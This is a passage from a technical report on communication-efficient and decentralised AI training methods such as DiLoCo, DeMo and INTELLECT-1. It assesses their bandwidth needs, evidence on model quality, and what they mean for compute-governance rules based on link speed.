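Quantisation means using fewer bits for each number. Streaming DiLoCo uses four, one for the sign and three for the exponent, so every entry becomes plus or minus a power of two. After receiving the entries, the islands add them up at 32 bits to keep training stable. A simple ring would need changes, because it passes partial sums from worker to worker, and rounding each sum to 4 bits would add an error at every pass.

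Low-rank compression replaces a large matrix with the product of two thin ones. A gradient for a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 parameters has 67 million entries. If the product of two 8,192 by 32 matrices approximates it well enough, a worker can send 524,288 numbers instead, which is 128 times fewer. *PowerSGD* (2019) uses this method. The compression is linear, which makes it compatible with all-reduce, according to lecture slides from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. If all workers multiply their gradients by the same thin matrix, adding the results gives the same answer as adding the gradients first and then multiplying, so a ring can sum the compressed updates directly.

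Sparsification means sending only some of the entries, usually the largest. The last row of the table includes only the values of those entries, but the receiver also needs their positions. Marking each of 70 billion positions as "sent" or "not sent" takes 70 billion bits, as many as the 17.5 billion 4-bit values. This simple scheme would require the line to carry 0.28 Gbit/s instead of 0.14.

The table's figures also rely on a ring adding sparse updates efficiently, which it can't do. Because the islands select different entries, each partial sum has more non-zero entries than the last, and the saving shrinks as the sum travels round. Developers therefore tend to use an all-gather, in which every island receives every other island's update, so the volume grows with the number of islands. With eight islands in the example, each would receive seven updates of 70 Gbit, or 490 Gbit, even without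 the positions. A ring carrying all the entries at 4 bits would need the same amount. With more than eight islands, dropping three quarters of the entries would increase the traffic. If the islands agreed in advance on a random selection of entries, a ring could add the updates efficiently and the islands wouldn't need to send positions, but Douillard and colleagues found that dropping entries at random did the most harm to the model.

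*DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate form of sparsification. Each worker keeps a running total of its own gradients, called its momentum, and divides this total into blocks of 64 by 64 numbers. It applies a cosine transform to each block, much as JPEG compression does to a picture, and sends only the k strongest of the 4,096 resulting coefficients. With k = 8 and a model of about 1 billion parameters, each chip uploads 27.6 MB per step instead of 2,417 MB.

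That is about 12 bytes per coefficient. A 32-bit value takes four bytes, so most of the traffic is probably positions, and a more compact format could reduce it further. These figures count only uploads. Peng and colleagues trained on 64 chips, and an all-gather would send each chip the updates of the other 63, about 1.7 GB per step. One version of their algorithm avoids this with a central server, which adds the updates and sends back only the sign of each entry.

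### Error feedback

Compression that always loses the same kind of information can push training in the wrong direction. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a single parameter. The true gradient is ¼, so the parameter should fall, but the measured gradient is noisy and equals 4 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. A worker that sends only the sign sends −1 three times out of four, so the parameter rises on average.

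Error feedback corrects this. The worker stores whatever compression left out of one update and adds it to the next. If g is the new gradient, e the stored error and C the compression, it sends C(g + e) and stores

e′ = g + e − C(g + e).

Suppose one entry of the gradient is 0.3 at every step, and the compression rounds down to whole numbers. Without feedback, the worker would always send zero. With feedback, the stored amount grows to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and at the fourth step the worker sends 1 and keeps 0.2. After ten steps it has sent 3 in total, which is the correct sum, though it sent some of that amount late.

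The stored error usually takes as much memory as the gradient. Peng and colleagues avoid this extra memory by storing the error in the momentum and subtracting from it all or part of what the worker has just sent. Without the subtraction, the workers kept sending the same few coefficients and training got worse.

### When the model itself is spread over slow links

All these methods assume that each island can hold a full copy of the model. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) points out that this rules out participants with only a chip or two. Those participants can instead use pipeline parallelism, where each holds only a few layers. The machines then have to exchange activations (the intermediate results for each token) in the forward pass and the gradients of those activations in the backward pass.

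At each boundary between machines, the volume in each direction is

tokens × width of the model × bytes per number.

The width is the number of values the model uses to represent a token between layers. If the 70-billion-parameter model has a width of 8,192, each token takes about 16 kilobytes. At 4 million tokens every 10 seconds, the traffic is 52 Gbit/s in each direction. Local steps don't reduce this traffic, because no machine can process a token before the previous machine has sent its results. For a given model and number format, the traffic therefore rises and falls with training compute, which makes it a better proxy than DiLoCo's traffic.

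Larger models need less of this traffic per operation. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) calls this the square-cube law. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes on the order of n³ operations, but the result contains only n² numbers to send. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, doubling the width roughly quadruples the computation per token in most layers but only doubles the activations.

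Ryabinin and colleagues tested the law on V100 chips over a 500 Mbit/s connection, with one layer per server. The chips were busy 18% of the time with layers the size of BERT's, a small language model from 2018, and 82% of the time with layers as wide as GPT-3's. A 100-millisecond delay, like that between continents, reduced the GPT-3 figure to 60%. An H100 performs about eight times as many 16-bit operations per second as a V100, so it would need a connection about eight times as fast to stay equally busy.

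The SWARM system assigns a changing pool of machines to each stage of the pipeline. A machine can send its results to any machine in the next stage's pool, so a slow or failed machine doesn't stop the run. The machines in each pool hold the same layers and average their gradients with an all-reduce, which is smaller than usual because it covers only those layers. SWARM also compresses activations to 8 bits.

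Compressing activations much further is harder than compressing gradients. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) explains that activations have less redundancy and that errors build up from layer to layer. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) states that methods that compress only gradients are not enough for a pipeline over slow links.

Ramasinghe and colleagues, who work at Pluralis Research, solve the problem by changing the model. The method is known as Protocol Models. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total and passes the total on. They force every layer to write its output into the same small set of directions, a subspace. The running total is then the token's starting vector plus something inside the subspace. Every machine stores a table from which it can look up the fixed part of the starting vector, so nobody needs to send that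 part. If U is a matrix describing the subspace, the sender and the receiver calculate

sent = (activations − fixed part) × U

activations = sent × Uᵀ + fixed part.

For a width of 8,192 and a subspace of 82 dimensions, the machines send a hundredth of the data, so the 52 Gbit/s in the example falls to about 0.5 Gbit/s. The machines also send the gradients back in the same compressed form. The subspace can shift slowly during training to follow the directions that matter most.

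Ramasinghe and colleagues describe the compression as lossless. The receiver does recover the activations exactly, but only because they restrict what the layers can produce. They argue that the restriction does little harm because the matrices involved drift towards a small subspace during ordinary training. They report no loss of quality, though only experiments can show whether that holds for much larger models.

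### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning comes after the main training run. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the best ones. Epoch AI explains that writing the answers takes more chip time than learning from them, even though it takes fewer operations, because a chip generating text spends much of its time reading from memory.

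The machines that generate answers compute no gradients and don't have to communicate with one another. They send text to the machines that do the training, about 40 kilobytes for a 10,000-token answer. The largest transfer is in the other direction, when the answer-generating machines download the latest version of the model.

In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the writing machines don't wait for that version. They often keep writing with one that is two to five updates old while they download a newer one. For the 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, the download is 140 GB. An island that fetched it every half hour would need about 0.6 Gbit/s and would send almost nothing back.

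The training machines still have to synchronise with one another, but they may account for only a small part of the compute. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run, the machines writing answers used four times as much compute as the training machines, according to Epoch AI, partly because the developers discarded groups of answers the model could learn nothing from. A link-speed rule aimed at gradient exchange would miss most of the compute in such a run.

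### What an island still needs

Apart from the writing machines in reinforcement learning, all of these systems still need some fast links. With DiLoCo, the chips inside an island still exchange data at every step, and tensor parallelism still needs the fastest links. Ryabinin and colleagues estimate that using tensor parallelism over a 500 Mbit/s connection would be practical only for layers more than 65,536 units wide, over five times the width of GPT-3. In another common arrangement, chips store different parts of the model and fetch the rest as needed. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* gives this as the main reason large clusters use links approaching 1 TB/s.

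Very large runs may be difficult even with such links. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data starts to limit training beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, although much larger batches might raise that limit.

An island also needs enough memory to hold the parameters and the optimiser's data. AdamW stores two extra numbers per parameter, so at 32 bits each, the total is 12 bytes per parameter, or 840 GB for the model in the example. That requires at least 11 H100s, with 80 GB each, before counting activations and gradients. DiLoCo also stores the shared parameters and the outer momentum, which raises the total to 20 bytes per parameter. Douillard and colleagues point out that Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of this addition in the server's ordinary memory and load only the fragment it is synchronising. For a model with 100 billion parameters,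 the fragment adds about 2% to the memory needed on the chips.

Memory limits how small an island can be, but the minimum is low. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, an operator could own 16 H100s without registering. Together, these have 1,280 GB of memory, which would hold a model of about 100 billion parameters at 12 bytes each, with no room for activations. For a larger model, the operator would need larger islands, a more compact number format or a pipeline across several islands. The American cluster definitions start at about 100,000 H100s, so an island could be hundreds of times larger than the memory minimum and still not meet them.

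Communication-efficient training therefore does the most to weaken two of the three uses of link speed: a cap on traffic between islands and a cluster definition based on the speed of the links between islands. The third, a chip-level threshold, still restricts something that large-scale training needs, although the H800 showed how little a chip can lose by complying with one.

### What the convergence proofs cover

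Mathematicians say that a training method converges if its error shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. Stich proves that local SGD converges at the same rate as ordinary data parallelism as long as the number of local steps is at most on the order of

√(T ÷ (K × b)),

where T is the number of steps, K the number of workers and b the number of examples each worker processes per step. The error then falls in proportion to 1 ÷ (K × b × T), so twice as many workers need about half as many steps.

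The proof assumes that the error is smooth, meaning its gradient never changes abruptly, and that the random gradients have limited size and spread. It also assumes that the error is strongly convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point, which is not true of neural networks. For errors of other shapes, Stich cites a proof with the stricter limit T^(1/4) ÷ K^(3/4).

DiLoCo far exceeds both limits. In the main experiment, Douillard and colleagues used 8 workers, batches of 512 sequences and 64,000 steps. For these settings, the limits are about 4 and 3 local steps, whereas the team used 500. This doesn't show that 500 should fail, because the proofs leave out constant factors and cover plain SGD, while DiLoCo uses AdamW and momentum. But we can't use the proofs to explain why 500 local steps work or to predict when that number will become too large.

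For compressed gradients, Karimireddy and colleagues don't need a bowl shape. They assume a smooth error, gradients that are right on average and limited in size, and a compression that preserves at least a fraction δ of each update, measured by its squared length. With error feedback, the smallest squared gradient over T steps is then, on average, at most

A ÷ √(T + 1) + B × (1 − δ) ÷ (δ² × (T + 1)),

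where A and B depend on the problem but not on the compression. Without compression, only a term like the first remains. The second shrinks faster and becomes negligible after a number of steps on the order of 1 ÷ δ², so in the long run compression costs nothing.

How long that takes depends heavily on δ. If the workers send the largest quarter of the entries, δ is at least ¼ and 1 ÷ δ² is at most 16. If they send 8 of every 4,096, the guaranteed δ is only 1/512 and 1 ÷ δ² is about 262,000, more than the number of updates in DeepSeek-V3's training run. The largest entries usually account for more than their share of the update, so training may do much better than this worst case, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

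Peng and colleagues also prove a bound on the size of the gradient for DeMo, under similar assumptions. One term in the bound shrinks only with more workers, in proportion to 1/√N for N workers, so with a fixed number of workers the bound stays above zero however long training lasts. The proof also requires a momentum coefficient that gets smaller in longer runs, but a constant 0.999 worked best in their experiments.

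A small gradient means only that training has reached a point where the loss is nearly flat, and the model there may be good or bad. The proofs do not establish how much worse a model will be after a fixed amount of compute, or whether that gap grows with the size of the model and the number of islands.

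## Controlled experiments: what reduced communication costs in model quality

Researchers measure how much quality a model loses when its workers communicate less by training it twice on the same data, once with ordinary data parallelism and once with a communication-efficient method. They then compare the two versions' benchmark scores or their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training.

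A test of DiLoCo inside one building measures the effect on model quality as accurately as a test between continents would. The workers wait for each exchange to finish, so they calculate the same numbers whether it takes a second or an hour. Such a test doesn't measure how long the chips would sit idle on a slow connection, and most published figures on that come from simulators.

### Model size and the number of workers

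The original DiLoCo experiments of 2023 used eight workers and 500 local steps. Epoch AI describes the result as a small reduction in performance for 500 times less communication. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) is more positive about the early work. It describes DiLoCo as comparable to or better than ordinary training for models of up to 1.1 billion parameters, but says that its performance with larger models was unclear.

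Charles and colleagues at Google trained models of seven sizes between 35 million and 2.4 billion parameters. They compared ordinary data parallelism with DiLoCo on 1, 2, 4 and 8 workers, which synchronised every 30 steps. They planned for about 20 training tokens per parameter, and searched for the best learning rate and batch size for each method at each size. Without this search, a method could look bad simply because it was run with settings that suit another.

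With eight workers, DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training at every size, but the gap shrank from 3.9% of the loss in the smallest model to 1.1% in the largest. Even 1% is worth having, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. In the ordinary runs it fell roughly in proportion to N^(−0.0953), where N is the number of parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². Together these give

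compute ∝ loss^(−2 ÷ 0.0953) ≈ loss^(−21),

so a developer who wants a 1% lower loss needs almost a quarter more compute. The last two columns of the table use this kind of conversion to show how much more compute eight workers would need to reach the same loss.

| Parameters | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, DiLoCo with 1 worker | Loss, DiLoCo with 8 workers | Extra compute, 8 workers against 1 | Extra compute, 8 workers against ordinary |
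|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.621 | 2.3 times | 2.2 times |
| 180 million | 2.950 | 2.943 | 3.019 | 1.7 times | 1.6 times |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.698 | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | 2.451 | 2.493 | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.351 | 1.35 times | 1.25 times |

DiLoCo with one worker does not reduce communication. It is ordinary data-parallel training plus an outer optimiser that acts every 30 steps, and it beat ordinary training at every model size tested. A company with all its chips in one building could use it too, so comparing multi-worker DiLoCo with the one-worker version better measures how much quality is lost by splitting the run. Comparing multi-worker DiLoCo with ordinary training shows how much quality a developer would lose by switching from current practice.

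Epoch AI reads the same results as a 1.5-fold loss of compute when going from one worker to eight. That is right for a model of about 550 million parameters and somewhat too high for the largest one in the table. It is also close to what follows from a formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their DiLoCo runs:

loss ≈ 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116,

where M is the number of workers. The compute penalty is then M^(2 × 0.0116 ÷ 0.0985), or M^0.236, which is 1.6 for eight workers. But the formula assumes the same percentage penalty at every model size, and the table shows that the penalty shrinks. For models of a few billion parameters, 1.35 is the better estimate.

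Epoch AI also extrapolates its figure to 10,000 workers, which it says would "naively" need six times the compute of centralised training. The fitted formula gives nearly nine times. Neither number is very reliable, because the data stop at eight workers. Charles and colleagues tried other formulas, and the one that best predicted held-out losses puts the number of workers in the exponent of N. Extrapolating that formula to 10,000 workers would give an absurdly high loss.

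### The 4- and 10-billion-parameter runs

Searching for the best settings takes too much compute for larger models, so Charles and colleagues used smaller runs to predict the settings for 4 and 10 billion parameters. At 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, ordinary training reached a loss of 2.090. DiLoCo reached 2.086 with one worker, 2.086 with two and 2.096 with four. Splitting the run between two workers therefore did not measurably raise the loss, and both versions did slightly better than ordinary training. According to the paper, they also cut total communication more than a hundredfold. This is more than synchronising every 30 steps would achieve alone, because DiLoCo works well with larger batches and the runs therefore needed fewer steps.

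With four workers, the gap stopped shrinking. It was 0.26% at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. The paper lists the gap at 4 billion as 0.18%, but the losses it reports give 0.27%. The curves fitted to the smaller models had predicted that four workers would be ahead of ordinary training by then.

The four-worker gap may not mean much. Predicting the settings a different way raised the one-worker loss at 10 billion parameters from 2.086 to 2.103, a change nearly three times as large as the gap. The gap is also small in compute terms, between 6% and 9%. But the claim that DiLoCo overtakes ordinary training in large models is based on runs with one or two workers. Charles and colleagues did not train any models above 2.4 billion parameters with eight workers.

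They also varied the number of local steps, up to 300. Synchronising at every step gave the worst results, presumably because the outer momentum does not suit such frequent use. With two or more local steps, loss rose with the number of steps, but less so in larger models. They also trained on up to 16 times the usual 20 tokens per parameter without readjusting the settings, and the comparison between methods hardly changed. This matters because developers often train well past 20 tokens per parameter to get more out of a model that is cheap to run.

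DiLoCo tolerates large batches, which gives developers a reason to use it even when they have fast links. With a larger batch, more chips can work at once and the run needs fewer sequential steps. In an idealised calculation of training time, Charles and colleagues found DiLoCo faster in almost all settings, including with 400 Gbit/s between data centres. A developer with no intention of avoiding a rule may therefore stop relying on fast links between sites.

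In simulations of a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and an estimated 20 seconds per step, keeping the chips busy 95% of the time required 687 Gbit/s with ordinary data parallelism. Plain DiLoCo required 72 Gbit/s with 100 local steps and 28 Gbit/s with 300. At 100 local steps, the volume of data fell a hundredfold, but the required speed fell only about tenfold because the data still go out in bursts while the chips wait. Nobody trained a model of this size for the comparison, so these figures don't measure model quality.

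### Decoupled DiLoCo

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026), which describes Google DeepMind's most recent version, removes most of the waiting. It divides the model into fragments, as Streaming DiLoCo does, but the islands no longer have to keep pace with one another. Each island sends its fragments to a central program running on ordinary processors. The program waits briefly, merges the fragments that have arrived and sends back the result, so an island that breaks down or falls behind doesn't hold up the others.

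In the main experiments, eight islands trained versions of Google's Gemma 4 on text and images. The model had 24 fragments, and the islands exchanged one fragment per step, so each fragment trained locally for 24 steps between exchanges. An exchange could take up to two steps. The table gives average percentage scores on seven text tests and seven image tests for runs without hardware failures.

| Model | Training tokens | Text, ordinary | Text, decoupled | Images, ordinary | Images, decoupled |
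|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 2 billion parameters | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 5 billion parameters | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 5 billion parameters | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| 9 billion parameters | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion active | 170 billion | 68.4 | 67.9 | 54.9 | 55.1 |

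The text scores are nearly equal. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper concludes that the method matches ordinary training at every scale, which slightly overstates the image results. In the shorter run with 5 billion parameters, the method scored lower than ordinary training on all seven image tests, and with 9 billion it scored lower on six of the seven. Chance alone would rarely produce such a consistent pattern.

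The deficit disappeared in the long runs. At 2 billion parameters, the decoupled model started slightly behind but was ahead on both averages after 1.3 trillion tokens. These runs are closer to how companies train models for release, so they probably deserve more weight.

The mixture-of-experts result was less predictable. These models need a rule that spreads tokens evenly over the experts, and each island could apply it only to its own tokens. The islands could therefore have come to favour different experts, but the scores held up. The team report a similar outcome for a model with 3.8 billion active parameters.

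The researchers also gave the 5-billion-parameter models the same short course of further training, to see whether it would reveal a hidden weakness. On a test of school mathematics, the ordinary model scored 23.8% and the decoupled one 35.4%. On a test of general knowledge, the ordinary model scored 21.4% and the decoupled one 18.6%. Their programming scores were almost equal. Because these were single runs and the scores differed this much in both directions, the results can rule out a large loss of ability but not a small one.

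In a 2025 study, *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker and colleagues got weaker results with a version of DiLoCo, which did worse than data parallelism even in the main training run. The team cite this as a sign that later training doesn't repair a model that fell behind earlier. The result also suggests that parity depends on careful engineering, which the method's developer is best placed to supply.

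### Why more workers do worse

The experiments partly explain why using more workers reduces model quality. The workers' outer gradients, which record how each worker's parameters have changed since the last exchange, were nearly perpendicular. Averaging M perpendicular vectors of equal length gives a vector shorter by a factor of √M, so with 16 workers the averaged update is about a quarter as long as each worker's own.

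The team therefore average the lengths and the directions of the outer gradients separately, so the combined update keeps its full length. In a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 islands, this raised the average text score from 52.7% to 54.5% and the image score from 28.2% to 33.6%, compared with plain averaging. (Both versions used plain averaging for the table that turns tokens into numbers, which worked best.)

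It did not remove the penalty. With ordinary training on 26 billion tokens, the same model scored 38.2% on images, more than four points higher than with 16 islands. With two, four or eight islands, it scored between 36.8% and 37.6%. The team expect larger models and longer training to reduce the gap at 16 islands, which fits the pattern in their other results, but they tested 16 islands only on this small model.

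The islands don't have to be alike or take part in the whole run. In one test, half of them used an older type of chip and the slowest ran 18% behind the fastest, before the team slowed some of them further. The scores stayed close to those of a version in which every island waited for the slowest. In another test, four islands worked throughout and up to 12 more joined for part of the time, to simulate using spare capacity at night. With the same total compute, the run finished in 62% of the time with almost unchanged quality. A cluster definition has to specify a set of machines, which would keep changing in a run like this.

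### How far developers can compress the updates

Local steps account for only part of the reduction in traffic. Streaming DiLoCo combined them with 4-bit updates and overlapping communication, and Epoch AI estimates that together they cut traffic by a factor of 100 compared with plain data parallelism. The Decoupled DiLoCo team reports that the overlap had little effect on model quality as long as the delay was short. However, developers can't freely choose which of these techniques to combine. In the tests reported in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, training with overlap but without fragments became unstable. The paper also found that overlap saved almost no time at low bandwidth.

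The Decoupled DiLoCo team tested how much rounding the updates could take, using a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens, with simulated hardware failures.

| Bits per number | Change in loss | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | baseline | 55.4 | 36.6 |
| 4 | +0.09% | 55.3 | 34.4 |
| 2 | +32% | 42.6 | 5.3 |
| 1 | +83% | 37.3 | 0.0 |

Using four bits did almost no harm to the model, but using two ruined it. More than half of the drop in the image score at four bits came from a single test, whose results also varied a lot between otherwise similar models.

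This limit applies to simple rounding, and other forms of compression may reduce communication further. The team mention MuLoCo, which Epoch AI describes as combining quantisation and sparsification with DiLoCo and a different inner optimiser. SparseLoCo takes a similar approach, and Covenant AI is using it to train a 72-billion-parameter model. DeMo cut each chip's uploads almost ninetyfold when training a model of about 1 billion parameters.

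Epoch AI judges that many of these techniques harm performance, though the harm looks modest in practice, and that many remain untested at scale or in combination. Combined tests matter because the theoretical savings multiply only if the harm from each technique stays small when a developer uses them all. Local steps and 4-bit updates have passed a controlled test together, in a small model. Dropping three quarters of the entries would save a further factor of four, but that saving needs its own evidence at each scale.

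### The headline figures

DeepMind announced the method with three comparisons to ordinary data parallelism. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) gives a required bandwidth of 0.84 Gbit/s against 198 Gbit/s for data parallelism, goodput (the share of time spent on useful training) of 88% against 27%, and average accuracy of 64.1% against 64.4%. The accuracy figures come from real training, while the bandwidth and goodput figures come from simulations, as the announcement says.

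The accuracy for ordinary training matches that of the 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, and the decoupled result is within a tenth of a point of the same model's scores under simulated failures. A difference of 0.3 points is within the variation between runs, so it is fair to call the two results equal.

The bandwidth figures are for eight data centres training a 5-billion-parameter model at one second per step, with chips busy 95% of the time. The 0.84 Gbit/s figure, less than a two-hundredth of what ordinary training needs, also assumes 4-bit updates. With 16-bit updates, the requirement is 3.3 Gbit/s, or a sixtieth. The difference matters because the team used the smaller model to test how 4-bit updates affect quality.

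The simulator may be a little optimistic. By the usual formula for a ring, a site that shares one of the 24 fragments every second at 4 bits has to send about 1.5 Gbit/s:

1.75 × 5 billion × 4 bits ÷ 24 ≈ 1.5 billion bits.

Two fragments are in transit at any time. The lower figure would make sense if the simulator lets each fragment use the full line. The saving would still be more than 100-fold.

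Both methods need less bandwidth when each training step takes longer. At five seconds per step, ordinary training needs 40 Gbit/s and the decoupled version needs 0.17 Gbit/s. So even the ordinary method could train this small model over links well below the 100 Gbit/s threshold in the US executive order.

The goodput comparison favors the decoupled system more than it appears to. It assumes 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, so a chip fails about every 26 seconds. The 27% figure is for a system that stops completely at every failure. A more modern system, which drops the affected group of chips and continues, reaches 58% in the team's own simulation. With 150,000 chips and the same failure rate per chip, the modern system reaches 88% and the decoupled one 98%.

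Still, the gain can outweigh the compute penalty. In the simulation with 1.2 million chips, going from 58% to 88% yields about 50% more useful training from the same hardware. Training with eight workers took about 25% more compute than ordinary training for the 2.4-billion-parameter model that Charles and colleagues tested. A company with very large clusters could therefore get more useful training from them by dividing its run into islands, even if all the islands were in one building with excellent links. However, the benefit depends on the failure rate, which is an arbitrary assumption.

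### A run over real distances

The Decoupled DiLoCo team also trained a dense 12-billion-parameter model on eight islands in four regions of the United States: one in the Midwest, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and three in the West. According to Douillard, the islands had 2 to 5 Gbit/s of long-distance bandwidth, which he describes as achievable with existing internet connections between data centres.

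Each step took about as long as it did with all the islands in the same data centre. Exchanging a fragment took longer over the long-distance lines, but it reliably finished within one step of computation, so the chips didn't have to wait. Ordinary data parallelism over the same lines was more than 10 to 20 times slower.

The Decoupled DiLoCo paper calls that last comparison "somewhat contrived" because the team made no effort to reserve more bandwidth, as a company would for a large run. The result for the decoupled method doesn't depend on that comparison. This result confirms, on real network links, the simulator's prediction that a few gigabits per second are enough for a model of this size.

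The team reports speed but not test scores for this run, so the evidence for equal quality comes from the other experiments. Measuring speed and quality in separate experiments would hardly matter with plain DiLoCo, because distance can't change what the workers calculate. It matters slightly more here because the central program merges whatever has arrived, so a slow connection can change which islands contribute to an update. The tests with mixed chips and simulated failures covered much the same problem, and quality held up in both as long as the program waited briefly for late arrivals. Without that wait, the average image score in the mixed-chip test fell from 37.0% to 25.7%.

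### The distance to frontier training

The largest run in which any of these teams found equal quality is the one with 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, which took

6 × 5 billion × 1 trillion = 3 × 10²² FLOP.

Charles and colleagues trained 10-billion-parameter models with about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP each, and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma took less than 10²² FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 used about a hundred times as much compute as the largest test. The American order required developers to report models at 10²⁶ operations, more than 3,000 times the compute of the largest test.

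Epoch AI puts the largest decentralised runs at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP and says that the largest models of 2025 used about 1,000 times more. Those models therefore used 2,000 to 20,000 times the compute of the largest equal-quality test, depending on which end of the range is used. Epoch AI also estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta can sustain about 3 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second. At that rate, the site could repeat the 5-billion-parameter experiment in under two minutes.

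These results may not hold at frontier scale. Some training problems appear only in large models or very long runs, and the stalled improvement with four workers shows that a trend from small models can fail within a tenfold increase in size. Still, almost all measurements so far suggest that the penalty shrinks with scale. With eight workers it fell steadily up to 2.4 billion parameters, longer training removed the deficit on images, and larger models lost less quality when synchronisation was rare. There is little reason to expect a sudden large penalty at the frontier, but a penalty of 10% or 20% would be compatible with all these results.

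### How much dependence on link speed remains

Suppose quality remains equal for much larger models. With the Decoupled DiLoCo schedule, eight sites and the step times that Charles and colleagues estimated, the ring formula gives the following average traffic per site.

| Model | Step time | Ordinary, 16 bits | Decoupled, 16 bits | Decoupled, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26 s | 436 Gbit/s | 18 Gbit/s | 4.5 Gbit/s |
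| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | 20 s | 939 Gbit/s | 39 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s |

With 4-bit updates, both models could be trained over links slower than any of those in the cluster definitions, including the 25 Gbit/s in the draft treaty. If an operator doubles the number of chips and each step takes half as long, the link still has to be twice as fast. But the operator can avoid this by using larger batches or synchronising half as often, and the experiments suggest that neither reduces model quality much within the range tested. Link speed therefore hardly limits training compute across a few large sites.

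The company with 60,000 chips at each of two sites is the easiest case because it needs only two workers, and two workers did no worse than one at 10 billion parameters. A rule that treats the sites as separate because the connection between them is slow would miss a training run that probably loses almost no model quality by being split.

Training is harder for the operator with many small islands. The draft treaty's registration limit is 16 chips, so an operator would need 128 islands of that size to match the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3. By the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted, this would take about three times the compute to reach the same quality, or around 6,000 chips to do the work of 2,000 in the same time. That estimate is far outside the range of the data, and better ways of merging updates may reduce the penalty, but no controlled test here gives equal quality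 with even 16 islands. A limit on island size would thus still make large-scale training more expensive, even where a limit on the speed of the links between islands would not.

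## Training runs carried out over slow links

The largest controlled test used 3 × 10²² FLOP. Start-ups have trained larger models over ordinary internet connections, using hardware from contributors on several continents. None trained the same model in a data centre for comparison, so their runs are weaker evidence about model quality than the controlled tests, but better evidence of how much training has been done over slow links.

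### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a dense model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens in October and November 2024. The run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, twice the compute of the largest controlled test. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes using up to 14 servers across North America, Europe and Asia, each with eight H100s. Connections between the servers carried 0.5 to 4 Gbit/s, whereas those in the best data-centre networks carry 3,200 Gbit/s.

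The team used DiLoCo with 100 local steps and sent updates at 8 bits per number. Together these cut the traffic by a factor of 400 compared with sending 32-bit numbers at every step. The servers computed for about 38 minutes and then stopped to exchange updates.

| Location of the servers | Median time per exchange | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 s | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 s | 85.6% |
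| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 s | 83.0% |

Each of 14 servers would send about 18.6 GB per exchange, according to the ring formula. In the slowest arrangement, this averages 54 Mbit/s over the whole cycle, a little less than the upload speed of a typical home connection.

The internet caused problems that would probably not appear in a simulation. Fast connections sometimes slowed for no apparent reason, so a program kept measuring their speed and rearranged the ring to avoid the slowest. When four of twelve servers dropped out at once, the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

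Meta trained LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B on the same number of tokens as INTELLECT-1, using about 30% less and 30% more compute respectively. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5%, between LLaMA-7B's 35.1% and LLaMA-13B's 46.9%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 72.3%, below both (78.2% and 81.1%). Meta's models were more than a year older, and developers had since learned to choose better training data, so these results suggest some loss of quality. They can't separate the effect of the slow links from that of the data and other choices.

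In a more favourable comparison, Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about the same on Epoch's index of general capability as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model of similar age and training compute. The comparison is loose because the Qwen model is small and specialised in programming.

### Consilience and the Pluralis models

Nous Research used its compression method, DeMo, to train Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Consilience trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, which works out at 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. This version scored lower than INTELLECT-1 on all seven of the paper's tests, despite using nearly five times as much compute. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%.

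Lidin and colleagues work on a competing project, but they tested every model with the same public software. They describe the Consilience run as ongoing, and its data included a multilingual collection and computer code, which may not help much on English tests. The result shows that a large amount of compute over slow links can produce a weak model, but not that the slow links caused the weakness.

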